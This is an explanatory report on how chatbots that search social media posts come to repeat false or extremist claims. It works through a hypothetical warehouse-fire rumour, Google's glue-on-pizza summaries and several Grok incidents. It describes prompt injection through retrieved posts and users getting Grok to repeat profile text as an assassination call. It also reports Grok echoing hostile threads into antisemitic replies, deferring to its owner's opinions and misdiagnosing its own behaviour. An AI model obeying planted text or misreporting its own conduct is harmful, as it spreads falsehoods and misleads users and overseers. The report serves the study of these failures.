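# Retrieval from social media posts as a source of false or extremist claims in language model answers

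## How posts and web pages enter a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The first popular chatbots answered only from what the model had learned in training. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and some also search social media. The model then uses the results to write its reply. Searching makes answers more current, but it also turns up rumours, jokes and propaganda, and a chatbot can restate a false or hateful post in an authoritative tone. Two episodes made the problem widely known. In May 2024 Google's search summaries repeated forum jokes as advice, and in July 2025 Grok, which the company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler.

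A chatbot that searches has two sources of information. Its *stored knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can produce without searching. Its *retrieved context* is the posts, pages or excerpts that a search adds to the model's input for one answer. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the technique of fetching documents and placing them in the input beside the question. Google, which also calls the technique grounding, recommends it for making answers more accurate and current. Retrieval does not change the model itself, so a false claim from a search result can disappear from the next answer if the next search returns something else.

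### From a question to an answer

In an invented case, a warehouse burns down on Marlow Street, next to a hostel for asylum seekers. Within the hour, somebody posts a false claim on X: "Asylum seekers started the Marlow Street fire and police are covering it up." That evening, a local reporter correctly writes that investigators traced the fire to a battery charger in the loading bay. She has not heard the rumour and does not mention the hostel. The next morning, a user asks a chatbot, "Did asylum seekers start the Marlow Street fire?"

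**Queries.** The chatbot rarely searches for the user's exact words. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks ChatGPT about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, a narrower one about a single compound. Google's version, query fan-out, sends several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn can trigger searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. In the Marlow Street case, the queries might be "Marlow Street fire cause" and "Marlow Street fire asylum seekers". The second query already uses the rumour's words, even though the chatbot has not yet retrieved a document whose origin could be lost.

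**Candidates.** A search engine or a platform's own index then returns possible sources. xAI's *X Search*, a documentation page updated in October 2026, lists four functions that Grok can call on X: a keyword search sorted by "Top" or "Latest", a search by meaning, a search for users, and a function that fetches one post with its parent posts and replies. The model chooses the functions and writes the queries. Developers who build on Grok can limit the search to certain dates, and can either restrict it to as many as 20 named accounts or exclude up to 20. These filters work because the index stores the account name and date of each post. A search engine likewise stores the address of each web page. So at this point the system has a good record of where each text came from, but no record of whether the person who blamed the asylum seekers was near Marlow Street.

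**Ranking.** The search returns more than the model needs, and a ranker puts the candidates in order and keeps the first few, the "top k". In the textbook design it goes by similarity of meaning. A separate embedding model turns the query *q* and each document *d* into vectors, long lists of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

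sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This formula does not include the source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and a machine-written post on the same topic may have similar vectors, and that a ranker that uses only similarity cannot rank them by credibility. Suppose the post about the fire scores 0.86 and the newspaper report 0.64 (these numbers are invented too). The post ranks higher because its author used nearly the same words as the user, while the reporter wrote about a battery charger. With k = 5, the model may receive both texts. If four other people have repeated the rumour in similar words, the report drops to sixth place and the model does not receive it.

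Commercial systems can consider more than relevance. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe AI search products as using a reranker that scores both credibility and relevance, though they could observe the products only from outside. Google says its AI features rely on the ranking and quality systems of its ordinary search. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much weight credibility gets. Some researchers have proposed making the source an explicit part of the ranking formula.

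**Excerpts.** Software then shortens long pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tried to copy the usual setup of the time. They slid a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) along each page in steps of 256, and kept only the window that best matched the question. They passed on the raw text without the page's address, date or headings. In a system built like that, the model gets two blocks of text about a fire, with no label on either. The cutting also slightly favours the post, which is short enough to arrive whole, whereas the report may arrive as the paragraph about road closures, without the one about the charger. Neighbours' replies correcting the post reach the model only if the replies themselves match the search or the model fetches the whole thread.

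The model writes its answer from a single input containing the question, the excerpts and the developer's standing instructions. Most products attach links to the answer, so readers can see where some of the material came from. The earlier steps do not determine how the model will use the excerpts. Asked about the cause of a fire, it might write from the same input that asylum seekers started it, with a link to X, or that investigators blame a charger and a rumour on X is wrong.

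### Why assistants search posts, and how often they cite them

The most obvious reason for a developer to search posts is speed. A model's training text stops at some date, so it contains nothing about a new fire, and in the first hour there may be no news report either. Posts appear within minutes. Users also bring new claims to the chatbot. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and a little over half of all requests asked Grok for information or to verify something.

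Some people who post are eyewitnesses, and others know about matters that no news outlet covers. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) says Google is showing more forum and social media posts beside its AI answers because people increasingly want advice from others with first-hand experience. Her example is a photography forum on exposure times for the northern lights. A forum may well answer a question like that better than a newspaper would.

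How often answers cite posts depends a good deal on the product and the question. The largest recent count for Google is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the AI-written summaries that Google places on its results page. Platforms with little editorial control supplied 14.2% of the links in the summaries, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. YouTube supplied 5.5% of the summaries' links, Facebook and Instagram 3.7% each, and Reddit 0.9%. X, TikTok, LinkedIn and several others together supplied 0.5%.

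Liu and colleagues put a panel of questions to ten AI search products in March 2026 and gathered 17,211 citations. Grok and Google's AI search cited Reddit more than any other site, while Perplexity cited YouTube most. Reddit's first place on Google seems at odds with the 0.9% that Xu and colleagues found, but the two teams used different questions. Half of Xu and colleagues' trending searches concerned sport, while half of Liu and colleagues' panel asked for product recommendations or for experience and opinion, which people go to Reddit for. Grok also gave far more links than ChatGPT or Google, with 52 per question against about 13 and 10.

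Social media's share of citations is mostly lower on medical subjects. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, traced 3.0% of 10,959 English-language citations to social and video sites. The figure was 8.2% for Google's AI Overviews, nearly all of it YouTube, and at most 1.5% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, found that social media account for 8.8% of citations among the 25 most cited sites. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) puts the share for social media and independent creators at 16.4%.

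These figures are only a rough guide to exposure. A link to YouTube may lead to a hospital's channel, and a model can draw on a page that it does not cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier audits as evidence that displayed citations are an incomplete record of what a system retrieved.

### When an answer contains a false or extremist belief

Here, a chatbot's "beliefs" are judged by the text of its answers, which anyone can check. An answer contains a false belief if it presents a false claim as true. A belief is extremist if it casts a whole people, faith or other group as inferior or as an enemy, or justifies violence against that group. The two categories only partly overlap. A wrong concert date is false but fairly harmless, while a call to expel a minority is a demand, which fact-checking cannot settle.

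A claim that the model takes from retrieved context can appear in the answer in three forms. The model may *assert* it, as in "Asylum seekers started the fire," which is a plain case of a false belief. It may *report* that others make the claim, as in "Posts on X blame asylum seekers." That sentence is true, and it helps the reader if the investigators' finding follows. Without the finding, it passes the rumour along, and "posts on X" may refer to the posts of one person. Finally, the model may *cite the source without comment*, for instance by listing the post among the links under a neutral paragraph about the fire. The text then contains no false claim, but a reader who clicks the link will find the rumour and may reasonably suppose that an assistant links to things it has found reliable.

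Chatbots can link to a source without repeating its content. Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had made up, planted distinctive phrases in them, and then questioned the chatbots for a week. Once Grok had begun to cite the articles, it linked to them in 94% of its 32 answers and repeated a planted phrase in 53%. Perplexity linked to them in 37% of its 35 answers and never repeated a phrase. The samples are small, but the gap is wide enough that an audit counting only links would misjudge how much of the invented material appeared in the text of the answers.

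Chatbots also produce falsehoods that don't come from search. A model may have learned the claim in training, invented it (which engineers call hallucination), or gone along with an opinion the user has already expressed. An auditor can usually separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the chatbot stops blaming asylum seekers once the auditor removes the post from its input, the post caused the accusation. If the accusation persists with search switched off, the model either learned it or made it up, and for a fire that happened after training, it must have made it up. If the accusation appears only when the user writes "we all know who did it", the model is agreeing with the user. Real cases can mix the causes, since a leading question also produces leading search queries, which retrieve the rumour.

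Xu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common unsupported claims are in a system that always cites sources. They split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. For 7.0% of the claims, none of the collected pages mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the pages conflicted on 1.4%. The researchers did not collect the text of social media posts, so part of this 11% may rest on posts they never saw. Under the most generous assumption about those posts, the total would fall to about 5.3%. A cited page supported the other 89%, but those claims were not necessarily true, since a summary that accurately copied the Marlow Street rumour from a web page would also have counted as supported.

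### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing strange answers. One recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. In a blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the two answers to different sources. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, which 9to5Google identified as Reddit. The rock advice came from satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The search found little else because hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks. Google also said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including those of supposed advice on smoking during pregnancy.

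Google denied that these errors were hallucinations of the usual kind, which seems right given its account of the two cases. In both, the system found a real page and restated its content. In the terms above, it asserted absorbed claims, without detecting that the writers were joking. Jokes are difficult for any similarity ranker to handle because a good parody of advice uses the same words as real advice.

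The company made more than a dozen technical changes, including limiting satire and humour, holding back summaries for nonsensical queries, and restricting user-generated content in responses "that could offer misleading advice". It did not publish the rules. In their 2026 count, Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of links in the summaries went to user-generated platforms, compared with 49.9% on the surrounding page. The lower share is consistent with a policy of limiting such content, but a single later measurement cannot show that the 2024 changes caused it.

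Google has since made posts more visible again. The previews that Budaraju announced in May 2026 quote forums and social media and show the creator's name, handle or community, which restores some of the information that the earlier steps remove. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* also describes a planned carousel of such posts for some searches. According to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026), some of Google's screenshots show these posts under the heading "Expert Advice", and other screenshots use "Community Perspectives". These headings are an odd choice, because the post that suggested glue on pizza could have appeared under either one.

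## Retrieved posts as evidence, as instructions and as a tone to copy

Google's search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza because the system treated a forum joke as evidence about cooking. A model may also obey a post as a command or copy its author's tone. Preventing one of these effects may not prevent the others, and all three have appeared in Grok's answers since 2025.

### Three effects of one post

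The invented post about the Marlow Street fire could have any of these effects. It serves as *evidence* if the chatbot relies on somebody's claim on X to answer that asylum seekers started the fire.

A retrieved post works as an *instruction* if it changes what the model does. Suppose the post includes a sentence asking AI systems to tell readers that the police have confirmed its story. If the model complies, this is a *prompt injection*, because the model has obeyed retrieved text that it should only have read. The poster doesn't need to be credible, since a model may follow the sentence without weighing the claim.

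A retrieved post works as a *tone to copy* if the model borrows the post's manner. A chatbot could name the right cause and still write, "For once it was a battery charger," where "For once" insults the hostel's residents. Language models copy tone easily because they first learn to continue a text in the style in which it began. Developers then train them to answer in an assistant's voice, but a long hostile thread can weaken that tendency.

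The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved posts as a single input, with markers separating the posts from the rest. Developers train the model not to treat commands in the posts as instructions. The separation depends on this training because the model processes every part of the input in the same way.

An investigator with access to the system could tell the effects apart by editing the post. If she changes the cause given in the post to lightning and the answer changes to match, the post served as evidence. If she deletes the sentence addressed to AI systems and the supposed police confirmation disappears from the answer, the post served as an instruction. If she rewrites the post in flat, polite words and the answer loses only its sneering tone, the model was copying the post's tone. Outsiders have seldom been able to run these tests with Grok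 on X, and rely instead on screenshots of deleted posts, press reports and whatever xAI chose to disclose.

### Grok on 8 July 2025

X users call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, often under somebody else's post, and the bot replies in public. According to xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), people typically use it for fact-checking, news and humour, among other things. Humour conflicts with fact-checking because a joke often plays along with the post above it, and a fact-check has to assess that post independently.

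On Friday 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the new instructions were to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

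Grok gave antisemitic answers before the week began. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes an exchange that the news site Gizmodo had reported by Sunday 6 July. A user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes into films. Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. eWeek noted that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. MobileSyrup reproduces a post from Monday 7 July in which Grok defended its remarks about Hollywood.

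xAI deployed a change to the bot's code at about 11 PM Pacific time that Monday, and the replies that made the news followed on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok then named a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths, and added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. The identification was wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the account that Grok had tagged seems to have been unconnected to the woman.

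Users asked Grok to explain the remark about the surname, and it answered with stereotypes about Jews. One account then invited Grok to pick a leader from the last century who could best handle "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described camps and the removal of rights. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Neo-Nazi accounts joined in and encouraged it.

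Some users told Grok that it had the wrong woman, and several said it seemed to be getting its information from far-right trolls. CBS News found that Grok acknowledged the apparent mistake several times and then went back to making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes within the same conversation. xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 PM Pacific time, when the new code had been running for a little over 16 hours.

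The next day, Musk pointed to the users, saying that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. In a post soon afterwards, reported by PC Gamer, he pointed to his company's own instructions, blaming a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate the bot.

xAI's fuller account came on the night of 11 July. The company apologised and wrote that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. Taken alone, that phrase suggests that the posts were the problem. The technical part of the statement describes something more specific. The code change had added eleven old instructions to Grok's prompt, and xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part at a time to see which part matters. These tests singled out three lines:

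- Grok should "tell it like it is" and have no fear of offending politically correct people.
- Grok should work out the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in its reply.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information that the post already contains.

xAI said the lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. It said the line about tone in particular made Grok stick to the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

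If that is right, the hostile posts served mainly as examples of how to speak, and the instruction to copy them came from xAI's own prompt. The incident would then not be a prompt injection, because the model was following its developer's instructions. Musk's first remark would also be only a partial explanation, since Grok complied with its users partly because the added instructions told it to match them.

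The other eight lines may also be relevant, although xAI did not list them among the causes. One required Grok to mention any news or world event related to the post, which may have encouraged it to bring up the floods. Another told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A third banned links and citations, so readers of those replies could not see which posts, if any, Grok had relied on. A fourth told it to make clear when it was guessing, but the reply that named Steinberg, as CBS News quotes it, contains no such warning.

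### Did the posts cause the replies?

Many people took xAI's statement to mean that Grok had read extremist posts and turned extremist. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Posts with false or extremist content were in Grok's input when it wrote the replies.
2. The replies repeated the claims or the tone of those posts.
3. With neutral posts in their place and everything else unchanged, Grok would not have written such replies.
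4. Therefore the posts caused the replies.

There is good public evidence that hostile posts reached Grok's input. xAI confirms it, and surviving screenshots show Grok answering inside such threads. It is less clear that a search found those posts. When a user tags Grok under a post, that post is relevant to the reply because the user chose to call Grok there. xAI's statement mentions earlier posts in the thread but not X Search. The July replies are therefore better evidence about bots that join hostile conversations than about what happens when somebody asks a neutral question and a search returns a stranger's rumour.

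Grok's replies differed in how clearly they repeated the posts. The phrase "future fascists" came from the troll account, and Grok used it as evidence of what a real woman had said. The answer about Hitler followed a leading question, which treated Jews as a problem to be solved, but nothing in the public record shows that Grok was repeating an earlier post that named him. That question, a tone copied from posts and what Grok had learned about Hitler in training would be enough to produce the answer.

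After users corrected Grok, it conceded the false identification but later resumed its attacks, sometimes in the same conversation. This also suggests that the retrieved posts influenced Grok as more than evidence, because the attacks should have stopped after the concession if the false identification had been their only cause. Copying the tone of the posts would explain why the attacks resumed, since the hostile posts were still in the thread.

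The claim about neutral posts is the hardest to assess, and the argument cannot do without it. Let R(i, p) be the share of hateful replies in a test. The variable i is 1 if the eleven added instructions are in the prompt and 0 if they are not, and p is 1 if the thread contains the original posts and 0 if neutral posts replace them. Then:

effect of the instructions = R(1, 1) − R(0, 1)

effect of the posts = R(1, 1) − R(1, 0)

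xAI's tests concern the first difference. After deleting the instructions, its engineers simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and the company reports that the problem was gone. The posts, in other words, were not enough without the instructions. (xAI had rebuilt other parts of the system as well, so this was not a perfectly clean comparison.) The argument above needs the second difference, which requires running the full set of instructions on harmless threads. xAI has published no such result, and no rates for any of the combinations.

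There is some evidence that R(1, 0) was above zero. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok produced Nazi references unprompted in some cases. This is suggestive at most, because an unprompted reply can still follow a hostile post further up the thread. The historian Angus Johnston went further and called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Ha's TechCrunch article *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

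Even a complete set of tests might not show how much the instructions and the posts each contributed. If removing either one stopped the hateful replies, both would be necessary, and it would make no sense to call one of them 60% responsible. xAI's word "susceptible" fits a joint cause of this kind. The July replies may well have needed both the posts and an instruction to match them.

### Instructions, threads and training as rival causes

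The added instructions cannot explain everything, because the answers about Jewish executives came at least a day before the code change, and xAI did not address those answers in its statement. They are consistent with the weekend's change to the system prompt, which NPR and PolitiFact both connected with Grok's behaviour. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the Tuesday, but apparently did not regard it as dangerous in general. On 11 July the independent AI researcher Willison (2025), in *Grok*, was surprised to find the same line in the prompt of Grok 4, a newer model that xAI had just released.

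The other instruction from that weekend, on media bias, told Grok to discount opinions from the media, which could have changed how it used its sources. A model that follows this instruction has a reason to distrust a newspaper columnist, but the instruction gives it no similar reason to distrust an anonymous account on X. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described in *Fortune* an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One answer cannot show that the instruction changed Grok's choice of sources, but such an instruction can affect which evidence a model takes into account even though it contains no claim about politics.

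The threads give some support to Musk's explanation that users had manipulated Grok. In the Hollywood exchange, one user remarked that films become hard to enjoy "once you know", another asked "once I know what?", and the question about a particular group came only later, when the expected answer was fairly obvious. Grok praised Hitler in answer to a question under a post by Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists. NPR compares the episode with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. But people post similar bait on X every day, and in June Grok had rejected the idea of Jewish control. A change in xAI's instructions explains the difference between June and July better than a sudden change in Grok's users would.

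The remaining possible source is training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the replies did not surprise him, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. Training must have played some part. Grok could hardly have explained why a surname was supposed to matter if its training data had contained nothing about antisemitic memes, unless the thread explained it first.

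Two points weigh against training as the whole explanation. xAI says that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Deleting a few lines also appears to have stopped the behaviour. Training may still have supplied the material that the instructions drew out. It is hard to say more because, as The Decoder observes, xAI publishes its system prompts but reveals little about Grok's training data or how it shapes the model's behaviour. It is also unclear from the public record whether the "significant" improvement of 4 July included a change to the model. If it did, the comparison with June is less useful.

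In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), American legislators asked whether xAI had followed its usual testing process before the updates of 14 May and 4 July, and whether those tests had shown any warning signs. Test results from before 4 July would be valuable because they could show how the model behaved under the old prompt, when nobody was trying to provoke it in public.

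### May 2025: an instruction without a matching post

In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim of a campaign to exterminate white South Africans. When one user asked whether a report about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok discussed attacks on farmers and never mentioned baseball. On 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

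This explanation is easier to accept than the one for July because the replies themselves support it. The subject stayed the same across unrelated threads, including ones about baseball and tax. If the posts had set the subject, it should have changed with them. Something common to all the replies must have introduced it, and the prompt is the obvious candidate. The public has only xAI's word for who changed the prompt and why.

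The baseball reply also shows that an instruction can make a model raise a subject without fully determining how it treats that subject. Grok called the claim "highly debated", which gave it more standing than it deserved, but also reported that South African courts and officials had described the narrative as imagined. In the same month Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and according to the senators' letter, xAI blamed the unauthorised change for that as well. It is not obvious how a prompt that names one political topic would lead to Holocaust denial, so the company's explanation for this reply needs more evidence than the public has seen.

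In an earlier case, in February 2025, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Telling a model to disregard some of what a search might return can distort an answer as badly as putting a false claim into its input.

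### July 2025: a meme about Grok as evidence about Grok

Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, asked for its surname and got the answer "Hitler". xAI explained on 15 July that Grok has no surname, so the model had searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) adds that xAI blamed the answer on articles about the earlier scandal.

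This is the clearest case among the Grok incidents of a model using a search result as evidence. The answer required a name, and the most prominent text that connected Grok with one was a joke about its own misconduct. There was no hateful thread to imitate, and the answer did not require any opinion about Hitler. The error resembles Google's advice on eating rocks, except that Grok's earlier outputs had helped create the source. Jokes, screenshots and news reports had kept the name in circulation after xAI deleted the original replies, and an accurate article about the scandal could mislead the model as easily as a meme.

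The evidence in this case is still mainly xAI's own account, because the company has not published a comparison of Grok's answers with and without search. But its explanation is plausible, because a model without a surname has no stored answer to give instead of what the search returns.

### July 2025: Musk's posts as a guide to Grok's opinion

The other problem with Grok 4 was that it searched for Elon Musk's own posts before answering some contentious questions. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". Other users saw the same behavior. The Verge reported in *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions* that when the data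 scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer were about Musk.

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. The prompt told Grok to look for sources that represented all parties to a controversy. He guessed that the model had connected two things it had learned, that it was Grok, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later confirmed something similar, saying that when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what Musk or xAI might have said in order to align itself with the company. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from one user's screenshot: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

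Musk's posts are excellent evidence of what he thinks but weak evidence about which side of a war deserves support. Grok replaced a question about values with a factual question about Musk's views, which a search could answer. It then treated his opinion almost as a command, although he had not addressed the posts to Grok. The account was genuine, so verifying it would not have helped.

When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and then answered "Palestine". Willison cautions that the same prompt can produce different results on different occasions. A handful of trials therefore cannot show whether the different search led to the different answer or whether this was ordinary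 variation.

xAI dealt with the surname and the Musk searches together, by changing the prompt. The new line required Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok, of Musk or of xAI. That was a sensible repair, and a narrow one. It told the model to disregard particular authors when a user asks for its opinion, and it offered no help with a stranger's post about a fire.

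### August 2026: text in user profiles

On 11 August 2026 Grok posted a baseless accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) reports that users had apparently manipulated the bot into repeating text from their profiles. The text appeared as Grok's own words on an account with a very large audience.

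This is the clearest of the Grok cases in which untrusted text controlled a reply. Grok published the accusation because users had found a way to make it reproduce the words, not because of the weight of evidence. No reasonable reader would take a slogan in a stranger's profile as proof of a crime. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that when users asked Grok to explain itself, it called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it. The model could evidently reject the claim when evaluating it as a claim.

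The label "prompt-injection glitch" for the incident came from Grok itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The label is reasonable, though a little loose. Strictly, a prompt injection occurs when a model follows a command in the material it reads, and the press reports describe Grok repeating what it read more than following a hidden command. Engineers would need to see the full input to know how far the profile text directed the reply.

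Grok's diagnosis should carry little weight. In July 2025 it had attributed its praise of Hitler to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI's investigation traced the praise to added instructions, not the underlying model. A chatbot generates explanations of its own behavior the same way it generates any other answer, and if it searches first, it may be repeating what people on X have said about it.

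## When retrieved text overrides what the model already knows

Grok had not learned a surname in training that contradicted the "MechaHitler" meme. More often, a model retrieves text that contradicts an answer it learned in training. This is a context-memory conflict, one of two kinds of *knowledge conflict*. The other is a conflict between documents, in which two retrieved texts disagree, as the post and the newspaper report do about the fire on Marlow Street. The model cannot tell from memory which of those two is right, because the fire happened after its training ended.

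### When a model should believe what it reads

A model may have learned in training that a certain minister is in office. If she resigns a month after training ends and a post on X reports this accurately, the model should give up its stored answer. But if another post puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 97 billion, the model should keep the usual estimate of about 86 billion, which it learned in training.

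Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, describe how a model adjusts a numerical answer after reading a claim. In slightly simplified form:

new answer = old answer + α × (claim − old answer)

α is the weight that the model gives to the claim. With α = 1, the model always follows its context, so it gets the resignation right but the number of neurons wrong. With α = 0, it always relies on its memory, and the results are reversed. Setting α = 0.5 gives the brain 91.5 billion neurons, which is still wrong, and it doesn't work for the resignation, because the minister either resigned or didn't. So α has to change from case to case.

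Many answers are not numbers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version. It starts with the probability the model gives each possible answer before reading the evidence, then lets the evidence shift each probability separately. Giving a source one overall trust score is a special case.

A sensible α depends on how likely the stored answer is to be out of date and how likely the post is to be true. The topic helps in estimating the first, since facts about government ministers change much faster than facts about the brain. It helps less with the second. If an event is recent, the model has good reason to search but not to believe the first post it finds, because rumours, such as the one about the asylum seekers, can also concern recent events.

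A model that rejected retrieved text would answer news questions poorly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, each based on that day's BBC reporting. In a comparison, accuracy was 51% to 61% with search off and 89% to 97% with search on. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The researchers attributed only 123 of 1,497 errors (8.2%) to a model overriding retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. These errors made up about 1% of all answers.

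These conditions were favourable because the BBC is easy to find and other reputable outlets usually carry the same facts. The results show that deferring to retrieved text works well when the search returns good journalism, but not what happens when it returns a rumour.

### Relevance as a substitute for credibility

In 2024 Wan and colleagues built a dataset called ConflictingQA to find out which document a model follows when two disagree. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for pages on each side, had two models label each page's position, and kept the pages where the labels matched. The version for Llama 2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

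They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only the information in those texts. This instruction sets stored knowledge aside, so the experiment is about conflicts between documents. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of contests in which the model's answer agrees with it:

WR(p, q) = E[ 1( f(p, p′, q) = yes ) ], with p′ drawn from P(q, no)

Here q is the question, p is a paragraph that supports "yes", and p′ is an opponent from the set P(q, no) of paragraphs that support "no". The model's answer is f. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average over opponents. The model saw each paragraph with at least five opponents, in both orders, because order can affect the answer. If p is paired with five opponents in both orders and the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten trials, p has a win rate of 0.7.

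Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a paragraph's win rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Similarity in meaning between the paragraph and the question, which a basic ranker uses, correlated strongly with the win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, whose balanced sample had only 38 paragraphs, compared with at least 242 for each of the other models.

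The researchers also edited the paragraphs and measured the change. Compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had no effect or made the paragraph slightly less successful. Making the text look more relevant did help. The simplest such edit put "The following text is about the question:" at the top, followed by the question itself. This raised the win rate substantially, even though the added sentence contains no evidence for either answer.

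In the Marlow Street case, the shared wording that raises the rumour's ranking could also make the model more likely to follow it.

These findings warrant some caution. The models saw no web addresses or headings, so they had little information about credibility to use. Another language model added the references, and it may be quite reasonable to ignore a citation inserted by a machine. Nobody gave these paragraphs to people, so the comparison with human readers comes from older studies of how people judge websites. The five models (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, Claude Instant 1 and GPT-4) are now several generations old.

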